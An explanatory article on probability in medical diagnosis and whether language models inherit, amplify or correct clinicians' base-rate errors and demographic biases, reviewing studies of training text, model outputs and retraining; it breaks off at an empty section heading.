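# Do language models inherit or correct clinicians' probability errors in diagnosis?

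## Probability in diagnosis and how a language model states one

Medical diagnosis means finding out which disease, if any, explains a patient's symptoms. Clinicians can rarely be certain, because most symptoms fit several diseases and most tests give a wrong result for some patients. A diagnosis is therefore in practice a judgement of probability, even when nobody puts a number on it. For decades researchers have compared clinicians' probability estimates with published evidence, and have mostly found that clinicians overestimate the probability of disease, both before and after a test.

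Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer the same kind of question. They learn medicine from text, much of it written by clinicians, so they might repeat clinicians' errors. They might also correct those errors, since the text includes textbooks and statistics papers that explain them, or they might make different ones. To tell these outcomes apart, readers need some vocabulary from probability and a rough idea of where a model's numbers come from.

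In *Embracing Uncertainty*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) advises clinicians to state probabilities as numbers, because "likely", "probably" and "maybe" mean different things to different people.

### From base rate to posttest probability

The base rate, or prevalence, is how common a disease is in the group the patient belongs to. A clinician adjusts it using the patient's history and examination to estimate the pretest probability, which is the probability that this particular patient has the disease before the test result is known. For chest pain, the history can add a lot. According to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a 1989 primer from National Academies Press, over 90% of men with typical angina (a characteristic chest pain closely linked to exertion) have coronary artery disease, compared with about two thirds of men whose pain follows exertion less predictably.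 Without such data, a doctor has to recall similar patients and estimate how many had the disease, which is largely guesswork.

Once the result is in, the doctor has a posttest probability. After a positive result it equals what statisticians call the positive predictive value.

How far a result should move the estimate depends on the test. Sensitivity is the share of diseased people who test positive. Specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative, so a specificity of 95% means that 5% of healthy people get a false alarm. The likelihood ratio combines these figures into the number by which a result multiplies the odds of disease:

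likelihood ratio of a positive result = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

likelihood ratio of a negative result = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

An exercise electrocardiogram, a heart tracing taken during exertion, is abnormal in about 70% of people with coronary artery disease and about 15% of people without it. An abnormal tracing therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 ÷ 0.15, or about 4.7, and a normal one 0.30 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.35. Symptoms and physical signs also have likelihood ratios. *Clinical Reasoning*, a University of Washington textbook, lists a likelihood ratio of 13 for a wide-based gait as a sign of lumbar spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal, though the confidence interval runs from 1.9 to 95.

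Odds are the ratio of people with a disease to people without it. Mandell, in *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies*, gives the example of a disease that affects 2 people in 10: its probability is 20% and its odds are 2 to 8, or 1 to 4. To go from probability to odds, divide p by 1 − p; to go back, divide the odds by one plus the odds. Bayes' rule, the law of probability that governs how evidence should change an estimate, then takes a very short form:

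**posttest odds = pretest odds × likelihood ratio**

### The same result at two base rates

Researchers at Harvard Medical School asked 61 physicians, hospital staff and students a question about a screening test, and most got it wrong (*Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*, Science News, 2014). If a disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test for it has a false-positive rate of 5%, what is the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease? The standard answer assumes that the test's sensitivity, which the question leaves out, is 100%.

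The likelihood ratio is 1.00 ÷ 0.05 = 20, and the pretest odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying them gives posttest odds of 20 to 999, which is a probability of 20 ÷ (20 + 999) = 0.0196. A positive result therefore raises the probability of disease almost twentyfold, from 0.1% to about 2%, which is still very low.

Counting people gives the same answer with less algebra. Of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive. About 50 of the other 999 (5%) also test positive. So about 51 people test positive, and one of them is ill. Psychologists call these counts natural frequencies, and people reason better with them than with percentages. In *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency*, Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023) found that before any training, 68% of medical students solved a problem stated in counts, while about a third solved one stated in percentages.

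If instead 1 person in 10 has the disease and the test is the same, the pretest odds are 1 to 9, the posttest odds are 20 to 9, and the posttest probability is 20 ÷ 29, or about 69%.

| Among 1,000 people tested | Base rate 1 in 1,000 | Base rate 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease, all testing positive | 1 | 100 |
| Healthy people | 999 | 900 |
| Healthy people testing positive | about 50 | 45 |
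| Share of positives who have the disease | 1 of 51, about 2% | 100 of 145, about 69% |

With real tests too, the chance that a person who tests positive is infected depends on how common the infection is. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) cites figures from Germany's public health institute for a rapid coronavirus test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. When 5 people in 10,000 carry the virus, a person who tests positive has a 2.0% chance of being infected. When 1,000 in 10,000 carry it, the chance is 81.6%.

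The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out a likelihood ratio from the probabilities before and after a test. AHRQ gives the example of an 80-year-old man with swollen legs whose chance of heart failure is about 2% and would rise to about 8% after an abnormal blood test. Dividing the odds after the test by the odds before it gives about 4.3. When a doctor or a model supplies both estimates, the same calculation gives an implied likelihood ratio, which shows how much weight the doctor or model in effect gave the test. This ratio can reveal a mistake about the test even when the starting estimate was also wrong.

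Bayes' rule is a theorem, but some of the measurements used in it are poor. National Academies Press lists 13 studies of CT scans for detecting the spread of lung cancer to the centre of the chest, in which the likelihood ratio of a positive scan ranged from 0.5 to 37. For a patient with a pretest probability of 50%, those ratios give posttest probabilities from about a third to 97%. Sensitivity can also change with the stage of a disease, and when a patient has several tests in a row, multiplying their likelihood ratios is valid only if the tests' errors are independent of one another. The correct answer for many realistic cases is therefore a range of probabilities.

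### When a wrong number changes what a doctor does

A mistaken probability harms a patient mainly when it leads to a different action. Doctors often have to treat before they are sure, and the treatment threshold is the probability of disease above which treating does more good than harm. Suppose that treatment brings a benefit B to a patient who has the disease and does harm R to a patient who does not, with both measured in the same units. If the probability of disease is p, the expected benefit is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × R. They balance when

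p = R ÷ (B + R)

Mandell applies this to clot-dissolving drugs for a suspected heart attack, with figures chosen for illustration. If the drug kills 1% of patients through bleeding in the brain and lowers deaths by 3 percentage points among patients who are having a heart attack, the threshold is 1 ÷ (3 + 1), or 25%.

The probability of disease that justifies treatment varies widely with the treatment. According to National Academies Press, many physicians would start blood thinners at a 5 to 10% chance of pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs, if the patient could not have the definitive scan. Mandell suggests that a doctor might want to be more than 95% sure before removing a lung for suspected cancer.

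Errors can be weighed by whether they change the decision to treat. With a treatment threshold of 25%, a doctor who mistakes the 2% probability above for 95% will treat about 50 healthy people for every ill one. At the higher base rate, the true probability is 69%, so a doctor who believes 95% is off by 26 percentage points but still treats, as a doctor with the correct figure would. Estimating 35% when the true probability is 15% is a smaller error, but it changes the decision.

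Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added a lower threshold for testing, below which a doctor should neither treat nor test. By this logic, a test is worth doing only if some result could move the probability of disease across a threshold. For a man with typical angina and a 90% chance of coronary disease, a normal exercise ECG lowers the probability to 76%, and most physicians would still treat him.

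Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) show in *The threshold model revisited* that the model fails when doctors define the disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a recurrent blood clot, because the calculation counts that event twice. They also observe that doctors' actual thresholds often differ from the calculated ones. A doctor's decision to treat is therefore weak evidence of what probability the doctor had in mind.

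### The most probable diagnosis and the one not to miss

A doctor assessing a new complaint draws up a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of diseases that might explain it. UW Pressbooks teaches students to include both the "most likely" and the "most lethal" diseases, which are often different. The American Academy of Family Physicians gives the example of acid reflux and costochondritis, an inflammation of the rib cartilage. Each might have a moderate probability, say 40%, but missing either at first does little harm, so the doctor can sensibly set them aside while ruling out a less likely but far more dangerous disease.

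A doctor who orders a scan for a lung clot may correctly think a clot is improbable. The same is true of treatment. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (2023) gives the example of malaria, which clinicians may treat even when they think it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly.

In studies of probability errors, the wording of the question affects which answers are correct. The answer to "Which disease does this patient most probably have?" depends only on probability. "Which disease would you want to rule out first?" is about probability weighted by harm, so a rare, lethal disease can be a good answer. If researchers put the second question to doctors or a model but mark the answers against prevalence, they will count some good answers as errors.

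In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) scored o1-preview, an OpenAI model of that year, separately on its written reasoning and on the "cannot-miss" diagnoses it listed. They argued that accuracy alone ignores how much diseases differ in severity. Physicians who graded the reasoning on 20 teaching cases gave full marks to 78 of the model's 80 responses, compared with 28 of 80 for senior physicians in an earlier study. From the first description of the patient, the model listed a median of 92% of the cannot-miss diagnoses, which was not significantly higher than the physicians' result.

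### Where a language model's probability comes from

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, developers run it over an enormous quantity of text, from web pages and books to scientific articles, and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the word that followed. Repeated often enough, this gives the model a good deal of knowledge, including medical knowledge. But the model is trained to predict what people wrote, so a disease's frequency among patients affects it only as far as that frequency is reflected in the text.

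Further training turns this text predictor into a model that answers questions. In one kind, developers train the model towards answers that people preferred when comparing alternatives. In another, they reward correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics or exam questions. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, get much of their skill from this second kind. Both kinds can change the probabilities a model states, so further training may introduce new errors or remove biases learned from the original text.

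Researchers get a probability of disease from a language model in three ways. What each method measures is a separate question from how well it performs.

A researcher can describe a patient to the model, ask how likely the disease is, and record the percentage it writes. This method is the closest to what researchers ask clinicians to do. The model's answer can vary, so researchers often repeat the question. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023), Rodman and colleagues collected 100 estimates for each question and compared their median with the median estimate from 553 clinicians.

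*The probability of an answer word.* Here the researcher reads the model's internal figures and ignores what it writes. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, asked whether a patient had a given disease, with "A" for yes and "B" for no. Before choosing, the model computes a raw score for each letter, and a standard formula turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

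P(yes) = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 for "A" gives about 88%. This percentage is the model's probability of choosing one word over another. It can reflect doubt about the patient, but a tendency to favour one letter would also change it, and Gao and colleagues warn against treating it as a pretest probability. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) raises a further complication with reasoning models, which form a decision over many steps and may only be copying out a conclusion when they write the answer word.

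A researcher can estimate a model's probability for a disease by asking for a diagnosis many times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and counting the answers. If 70 of 100 answers are pneumonia, the estimate is 70%. This differs from averaging 100 written percentages, because the answers contain no percentages. The method can overstate the probability. If a model assigned pneumonia a 70% probability but always named the most probable disease, all 100 answers would be pneumonia and the estimate would be 100%.

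## What inheriting an error means, and what training text could pass on

When clinicians and a model both overestimate the probability of a disease, the model may have learned the error from what clinicians wrote. Other causes can produce the same overestimate, and they need different remedies. Changing the training text, for example, will not help if the error comes from the way people phrase their questions.

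### Five possible outcomes

Suppose a patient has about a 5% probability of a disease, based on published evidence, but clinicians who read the case estimate 30%. The table lists five possible outcomes of giving the same case to a model, with an invented estimate for each.

| Outcome | Model's estimate | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | 30% | The model errs most on the diseases where its training text is most misleading, and errs less after retraining without that text. |
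| Amplification | 60% | The error depends on the text in the same way, but is larger than the error in the text. |
| Resemblance | 30% | The error has another cause. It does not follow the text from disease to disease, and a reworded question may remove it. |
| Correction | 7% | The model comes closer to the evidence on the cases where clinicians go wrong. |
| An error clinicians do not make | 0.5% | The model errs in the opposite direction, or on cases that clinicians judge well. |

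A language model inherits an error from clinicians when it makes the error because it was trained on text that contains it. The model's error must also have the same direction and pattern as the clinicians' error. Comparing patterns requires more than one case. With fifty, for example, a researcher can check whether the model overestimates probabilities most in the cases where clinicians do.

A model can seem to correct clinicians' errors just by giving low percentages for everything, because it will beat clinicians on any set of cases where they guess too high. Researchers have to include patients who probably do have the disease to tell this habit from better knowledge. A single model may also correct some errors and repeat others. For instance, it may apply Bayes' rule correctly when a question supplies the numbers but overestimate when it has to supply them itself.

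### Why a matching error does not show inheritance

A model trained on clinicians' writing may overestimate the probability of a disease by about as much as clinicians do without having learned the error from them. The argument for inheritance usually rests on just this evidence, the similar overestimates and the training on clinicians' writing.

Clinicians who make a probability error in a study may never have written it down. They gave a percentage because a researcher asked for one, and they seldom do so in daily work. Much medical text also comes from other people. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, used GPT-4o to sort web pages containing clinical abbreviations in Dolma, an open text collection used to train the OLMo models. For a typical abbreviation, between a third and a half of the pages were research publications, and only 1 to 2% came from clinicians'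 forums. Pages that endorsed debunked medical claims came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, so an exaggerated risk in a model's training text could easily have come from a commercial site rather than a clinician.

That the model read clinicians' writing does not mean the error survived later training, which could also have added a similar one.

The wording of a question can also produce a similar error. Jia and colleagues tested four general models on 12 disputed or debunked claims, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. When the question asked whether there was any evidence for a claim, 10% of answers supported it. When the question was worded as if the claim were true ("How does X cause Y?"), 31% did. The models and their training text were the same both times, so the wording alone tripled the error rate.

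An invented case shows how hard it can be to tell why a model makes the same error as clinicians. A 40-year-old woman has chest pain, and the reference range for the probability of a clot in her lungs is 2 to 5%. Clinicians' median estimate is 20%, and so is the model's. A researcher then asks the model about five other possible causes, one at a time, and it gives each of them 20 to 30%, which brings the total for all six to about 150%. Apparently the model gives a figure of that size to any disease a question names. When the researcher asks it to divide 100% among the six causes, it gives the clot 4%.

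The researcher then gives clinicians the reworded question, and their estimate drops to 5%, so their error also depended on the wording. The model's error may therefore still be inherited, even though it depends on how the question is worded. The model may have learned from human writing to treat any named disease as a serious candidate, or later training may have taught it to take every suggestion in a question seriously. Both explanations predict all the answers collected so far. More questions of this kind will not decide between them, but training a model on different text might.

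### How text could carry an error

Doctors write case reports about patients who are unusual, so the number of reports on a disease is a poor guide to the number of patients. The distortion is simple to calculate:

ratio of reports = ratio of patients × ratio of write-up rates

Suppose a common condition has 1,000 patients for every patient with a rare one, and doctors write up 1 in 10,000 patients with the common condition and 1 in 20 with the rare one. Each patient with the rare condition is then 500 times as likely to be written up, so the ratio of common to rare falls from 1,000 to 1 among patients to 2 to 1 among reports. A program that estimated how common a disease is from how often people describe it would badly overestimate how common the rare condition is.

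Nobody in this example made a mistake. The doctor who wrote up the rare disease knew it was rare and may have said so. But clinicians read the same journals, and if vivid reports raise their estimates too, they and the model will share an error. The model would then have inherited the error from the text rather than from clinicians' judgement.

Hospital notes record the diagnosis the doctor reached and the tests ordered, but rarely a probability. A doctor who thinks a clot is 5% likely and a doctor who thinks it is 40% likely may both order a scan and write "rule out pulmonary embolism". A model trained on these notes would learn that clots are often mentioned when patients have chest pain, which may not reflect how often those patients have clots.

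Most open models have little chance to inherit errors this way, because their developers did not train them on patient records. Jia and colleagues compared how often 100 abbreviations appeared in one hospital's discharge notes and in Dolma, and found almost no relation (a rank correlation of 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order). "AVSS", for "afebrile, vital signs stable", appeared 10,766 times in the notes and about 12 times in Dolma. Some medical models are trained on hospital notes. One of them, MeLLaMA, explained 84% of the abbreviations correctly, compared with 61% for the model it was built on.

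An examination question needs one defensible answer, so its author gives the patient memorable, textbook signs of a disease, and a patient with those signs nearly always has it. In a clinic, a patient with one of those signs more often has a different, more common illness. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues, 2025) describes training on question sets such as MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance questions, as a leading way to build medical models. This training rewards a model for going straight from a striking sign to a diagnosis.

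### How text could carry the correction

Other text works against these distortions. Epidemiological papers report how common diseases are, guidelines identify patients whose probability of disease is low enough to skip a test, and textbooks teach Bayes' rule with worked examples.

Medical training text can contain far more research papers than guidelines or textbooks. Maslenkova and colleagues built a medical training collection of 89 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and research abstracts and articles make up more than nine tenths of it. Its 9,377 clinical guidelines total about 30 million tokens, or roughly one in 3,000, and it contains only 20 open textbooks.

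A small share of the text can still have a large effect if little else contradicts it. Among documents that took a side on each of the debunked claims, Jia and colleagues estimated the share that supported it. In Dolma, about 46,000 documents supported a link between vaccines and autism, but they were only 31% of those taking a side. The share was 61% for the claim that fluoride in water causes cancer and 66% for the claim that magnets relieve arthritis, and none of the three models with public training text denied either claim. This share predicted the models' answers better than the number of supporting documents did, though the evidence is limited because it covers only 12 claims.

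If the same holds for base rates, a model has a good chance of learning the correct prevalence of a disease, because few documents state a wrong figure. Using the figure is harder, because each case report adds another patient who has the disease without contradicting the stated prevalence. A model could therefore give the correct prevalence when asked and still overestimate the probability that a particular patient has the disease.

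### Comparing word counts with models' answers

The most direct way to look for inheritance is to count associations in the training text and check whether a model's answers match them. Two research groups did this in 2024 for associations between diseases and patients' race or gender.

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) studied two model families, Pythia and Mamba, trained only on The Pile, an 825-gigabyte public collection of English text. They counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared in that text within 250 tokens of words for six racial or ethnic groups and three genders. They then measured the probability each model assigned to sentences stating that patients with a given disease usually belong to a given group. They averaged the results over ten wordings to rank the groups for each disease.

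The models' rankings matched the text only loosely. White was the most frequent racial term in the text for 87 of the 89 diseases, while the models ranked either Black or White first for most of them. The top group in the models' rankings generally agreed poorly with the top group in the text. Agreement was strong only at the bottom, where both ranked Pacific Islanders last. For gender, the larger models followed the text less closely than the smaller ones. These results support a weaker claim than the one in the paper's introduction, which is that differences in the text align with the models' output regardless of model size.

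Chen and colleagues also compared the rankings with US health survey figures, which were available for 15 of the diseases. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Tau was near zero for Pythia and Mamba. Among other open models of the time, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen1.5, the highest value was 0.33 and the median was −0.05. Pythia and Mamba usually agreed better with The Pile than with the survey, especially on gender, as expected if they inherit errors from their training text.

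Part of this mismatch may come from how it was measured. The survey figures are rates (cases per 10,000 people in each group), while the test sentences are about which group most patients belong to. Native Americans are about 0.7% of the US population and non-Hispanic White people about 58%. If a disease were twice as common among Native Americans, they would rank first by rate, but White patients would still outnumber them by about 40 to 1. The comparison would then count a model as wrong for correctly describing the typical patient as White. The word counts are also noisy, since they include "white" in phrases like "white blood cells".

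*Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) counted terms for 18 diseases in RedPajama, an open collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, and compared the results with US patient figures and with patients invented by GPT-4. Only about 8% of disease mentions had a racial term in the surrounding 100 words. Of those terms, 46% were for Black people, who are 12% of the US population.

GPT-4's errors were often larger than the text's. The text slightly overrepresented Asian patients with hepatitis B and Black patients with high blood pressure, and GPT-4 overrepresented them by much more, as amplification would predict. The text mentioned Hispanic patients with tuberculosis too seldom, but GPT-4 described them too often, so counts of nearby words cannot explain that error. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the model may link Hispanic patients to tuberculosis through something else,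 such as poverty. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training text, so the comparison assumes that it resembles RedPajama, which imitates the text Meta used to train its first LLaMA models.

### The patients that models invent

Zack and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to write short descriptions of patients with 18 conditions and compared the patients' race and gender with US figures. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) reports that 97% of GPT-4's patients with rheumatoid arthritis were female.

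Models newer than GPT-4 have not clearly done better. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and collected 36,000 descriptions. They counted a condition as misrepresented when a group's share was off by more than 20 percentage points.

| Model | Conditions misrepresented by race | By gender | Median excess of Black patients |
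|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 15 points |
| o3-mini | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 44 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 31 points |

Xing and Gouliev (2025), in *First, Do No Harm (with LLMs)*, explicitly told GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 to follow the epidemiological distributions, but all five still departed from them on all ten conditions tested. Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, found that GPT-4 overrepresented men in 14 of 15 heart and circulation conditions. The newer GPT-4o did so in 11, and the average excess fell from 30 to 19 points. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than any of these.

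Some of this exaggeration may come from the task. Most people with lupus are women, so a model that always described the most typical patient would describe only women, even if it had learned the true share. Docking and colleagues raise this possibility, and it fits their finding that both models exaggerated the share of whichever gender was in the majority. It does not fit the results for high blood pressure, where the models described too many Black patients although most Americans with the condition are not Black, or for heart failure, where 90% of GPT-4's patients were men when the true figure is about 50%.

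Accurate text may also have contributed. Docking and colleagues read DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for 20 of the patients it created and found that it justified its choices with phrases such as "more prevalent in", without any figures. Textbooks do say that sarcoidosis is more prevalent in Black Americans, but that compares rates and doesn't give the share of patients who are Black. If the model treats it as a reason to make nearly every patient Black, it is misusing a true statement, and removing false statements from the training text would not prevent the error.

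What these studies measure is also some distance from the probability of disease. If men and women are equally numerous, Bayes' rule gives

P(disease in a man) ÷ P(disease in a woman) = share of patients who are men ÷ share who are women

Taken literally, GPT-4's figure of 90% would make heart failure nine times as probable in a man as in a woman, when the true ratio is about one. But this ratio doesn't show how common the model estimates heart failure to be overall, because it would be the same whether that estimate was 1% of adults or 20%. Clinicians' best-documented error is in estimating how common a disease is overall.

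A skew in the patients a model generates doesn't necessarily affect its diagnoses either. Xing and Gouliev also gave the models ten real emergency cases and changed only the patient's race. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 showed no significant differences in how they ranked the correct diagnoses, although both had generated skewed sets of patients. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed 2 significant differences, Llama 3.3 4 and Grok 3 8. With ten repetitions per version, the test could have missed small effects.

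Krieger and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 50 real hospital notes and asked GPT-4o for a ranked list of diagnoses 100 times per version. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management* (2026) reports that studies of this kind rarely measure how much the answers vary when nothing changes. Accuracy differed significantly between the two versions in 11 notes, and was worse for the female version in 8 of them and better in 3. In 4 of the 11, GPT-4o also ranked anxiety or panic disorder higher when the patient was a woman.

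Clinicians are known to mistake women's heart symptoms for anxiety, so the model and clinicians share this diagnostic error. Krieger and colleagues suggest that the model learned it from text in which women's symptoms appear alongside words like "stress". That is plausible, but they did not examine any training text, and most of the differences in ranking were small.

### Term frequency and diagnostic accuracy

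Other studies test whether models are more accurate on things that appear more often in their training text. Jia and colleagues tested models on 147 meanings of clinical abbreviations and estimated how many documents in each model's training text used the abbreviation in that sense. The rank correlation between this count and the model's accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.72. Larger models needed fewer examples. On the 100 abbreviations from discharge notes, the first LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, scored between 54% and 71%, and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96%. Better models can therefore have smaller gaps in knowledge caused by rare mentions. Rare diseases show the same relation between publication and accuracy.

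Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, went a step further and built a program that diagnoses from word counts alone. They gave it 719 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, each with five possible diagnoses. GPT-4o first picked out five findings from the patient's story. For every candidate disease, the program then looked up how often the training text mentioned the disease and how often each finding appeared near it, and calculated

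score = P(disease) × P(finding 1 | disease) × … × P(finding 5 | disease)

This is Bayes' rule with the assumption that findings are independent once the disease is fixed. The program has no patient data, so it uses the disease's share of the text as P(disease), which treats how much is written about a disease as a measure of how common it is. One question describes a woman with double vision, a drooping eyelid and weakness that worsens with exercise. The program ranked the correct answer, myasthenia gravis, first.

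| Training text | Word-count program | Model trained on that text or a close copy |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 46.7% | OLMo Instruct 7B: 44.1% |
| RedPajama | 44.5% | LLaMA 65B: 47.0% |

Random guessing would score 20%. The individual answers do not support the conclusion that the models also diagnose by counting. If OLMo and the program had succeeded on unrelated sets of questions, both would have been right on about 20.6% of them. Both were right on 24.8%, but the overlap would have been far larger if the model had relied on the same counts. OLMo and the program reached similar totals in mostly different ways, and a comparison of average errors between clinicians and a model could miss the same kind of difference.

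Both models in the study are old and weak by current standards. But the result does show that word association helps in answering exam questions, so a high score is poor evidence that a model uses realistic base rates.

### Changing the training and measuring the effect

Correlations between training text and a model's output don't establish cause, but a few groups have run experiments. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) edited part of the training text of OLMo 2, an open model, and repeated that part of its pretraining. In one test they replaced documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris". The model then learned fewer of the targeted facts, but its accuracy was still 31 to 67 points higher than it would have been from always guessing the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentioned either half, the model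 stopped learning the targeted facts completely. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

In a second test they swapped "he" and "she" in documents about stereotyped professions. The retrained models were less biased at working out which worker a pronoun referred to, so words appearing together in text can cause a skewed association. The test of facts suggests that this is only part of the cause, which would also explain why the rankings in *Cross-Care* followed the text so loosely.

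Maslenkova and colleagues trained three types of model on each of three text collections of equal size, one medical and two general. When asked to continue sentences about people of different ethnic groups, the models trained on medical text generally wrote more neutrally than Wikipedia, while those trained on one of the general collections tended to write more positively. The choice of training text clearly affected the output, but the collections differ in so many ways that the experiment cannot show which documents were responsible.

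None of these experiments measured the probability a model assigns to a disease. A medical version would have to add or remove training text such as case reports, then ask the retrained models how likely a disease is in particular patients.

Later training makes it harder to tell where a model's biases came from. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each other's instruction data, the example answers that teach a model to respond to requests, and measured 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, which suggests that biases come mainly from pretraining. However, OLMo and T5 also differ in design, so the similarity may not be due to pretraining text alone. And on the three biases for which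 the paper compares the original models before and after instruction training, the scores were close to zero beforehand, so any bias that came from pretraining became visible only after instruction training.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) directly tested how models use base rates, though outside medicine. He asked six open models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and told them what share of the texts came from an AI. Raising that share from 20% to 80% changes the odds of AI authorship from 1:4 to 4:1, so by Bayes' rule the odds for every text should rise 16-fold. After pretraining alone, the models' odds rose between 1.2-fold and 4-fold, which is base-rate neglect. After later training, five of the six overreacted, with odds rising at least 39-fold.

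These odds are calculated from the probabilities the models assign to the answer words, which later training made more extreme in general. The size of the effect also depended on how the sentence giving the share was worded. The change of direction still matters in a search for inherited errors, because if the original neglect came from human writing, a researcher who tested only the finished models would have seen the opposite error and missed the neglect.

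## Base rates when the numbers are given

The clearest test of base-rate neglect is a question that states the base rate, because a wrong answer then can't be due to ignorance of how common the disease is. The best-known example is the earlier screening puzzle, with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a 5% false-positive rate and an answer of about 2%. Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys used it in *Interpretation by physicians of clinical laboratory results* (1978). According to *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022), they asked 20 interns, 20 fourth-year medical students and 20 attending physicians (senior hospital doctors) at four Harvard teaching hospitals.

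Manrai and colleagues repeated this study in the 2014 Harvard quiz described earlier. In *Can artificial intelligence improve medicine's uncomfortable relationship with Maths?*, Valetopoulou, Williams and Marcus (2024) repeated it again at a British hospital and compared the three sets of answers.

| Study | Correct answer | Answered 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Casscells and colleagues, 1978 | 11 of 60 (18%) | 27 of 60 (45%) |
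| Manrai and colleagues, 2014 | 14 of 61 (23%) | 27 of 61 (44%) |
| Valetopoulou and colleagues, 2024 | 10 of 60 (17%) | 34 of 60 (57%) |

The samples are too small for the differences between them to mean much, but they show no sign of improvement in more than four decades.

Other puzzles of this kind give similar results. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 22 studies in which health professionals or students had to combine a pretest probability with a test's accuracy. In the 13 studies that reported how many people answered correctly, the share ranged from 0% to 61%. Most participants overestimated the probability of disease after a positive result. In one study, 56% of participants gave a higher probability after a negative test than before it. Experience did not clearly help. Two studies found no difference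 between students and qualified doctors, and in another, 29% of newly qualified doctors were accurate compared with 15% of more experienced ones.

### Why people answer 95%

One explanation is that people ignore the base rate. That amounts to starting from even odds, and multiplying 1 to 1 by the test's likelihood ratio of 20 gives odds of 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95%.

Another explanation is that people confuse probabilities that sound alike, such as sensitivity, P(positive | disease), and posttest probability, P(disease | positive). In the Harvard puzzle, people making the same kind of mistake would read "5% of healthy people test positive" as "5% of people who test positive are healthy" and conclude that the other 95% are ill. Both explanations predict this answer, so answers to the puzzle, the most famous question in this field, can't show which explanation is right.

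In one version of a puzzle about mammograms, 1% of women have breast cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and 10% of healthy women test positive.

| Way of answering | Answer |
|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 8 ÷ (8 + 99), about 7% |
| Starting from even odds | 80 ÷ (80 + 10), about 89% |
| Giving the sensitivity as the answer | 80% |

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) reports that physicians mistakenly give the sensitivity as the probability of disease after a positive test. This error fits a confusion between the two probabilities better than an assumption of even odds before the test. Whiting and colleagues also favour this kind of explanation, suggesting that people lose track of which group of patients a percentage describes. Doctors who confuse the two ignore the base rate only as a side effect, so reminding them that the disease is rare may not help if they believe that the 80% sensitivity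 already answers the question.

Leaving out the base rate does not fully explain doctors' errors, and the clearest evidence is a trial in which the base rate hardly mattered. In *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues (2015) asked 874 doctors about an invented disease, "Green syndrome", with a pretest probability of 50% and a test with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity. A doctor who ignored the stated 50% and started from even odds would still have reached the correct probability of disease after a positive result, 86%. Yet only 30 of the 255 doctors who read the figures as plain text got it right.

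These doctors also tended to guess too low. The group averages that Ben-Shlomo and colleagues report work out to about 76% overall. A doctor who gave the sensitivity as the answer would have said 60%, which is an underestimate, although the same mistake leads to a large overestimate in the mammogram puzzle. Both results fit an older finding from psychology, mentioned by Whiting and colleagues, that people adjust their estimates too little after strong evidence and too much after weak evidence.

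Clinicians' well-documented tendency to overestimate probabilities depends partly on which puzzles researchers choose. When the right answer is 2%, almost every mistake is an overestimate. A language model that got such a puzzle wrong for any reason would probably overestimate too, so we could learn little about the cause of its error from the fact that clinicians err in the same direction.

### Counting people instead of using percentages

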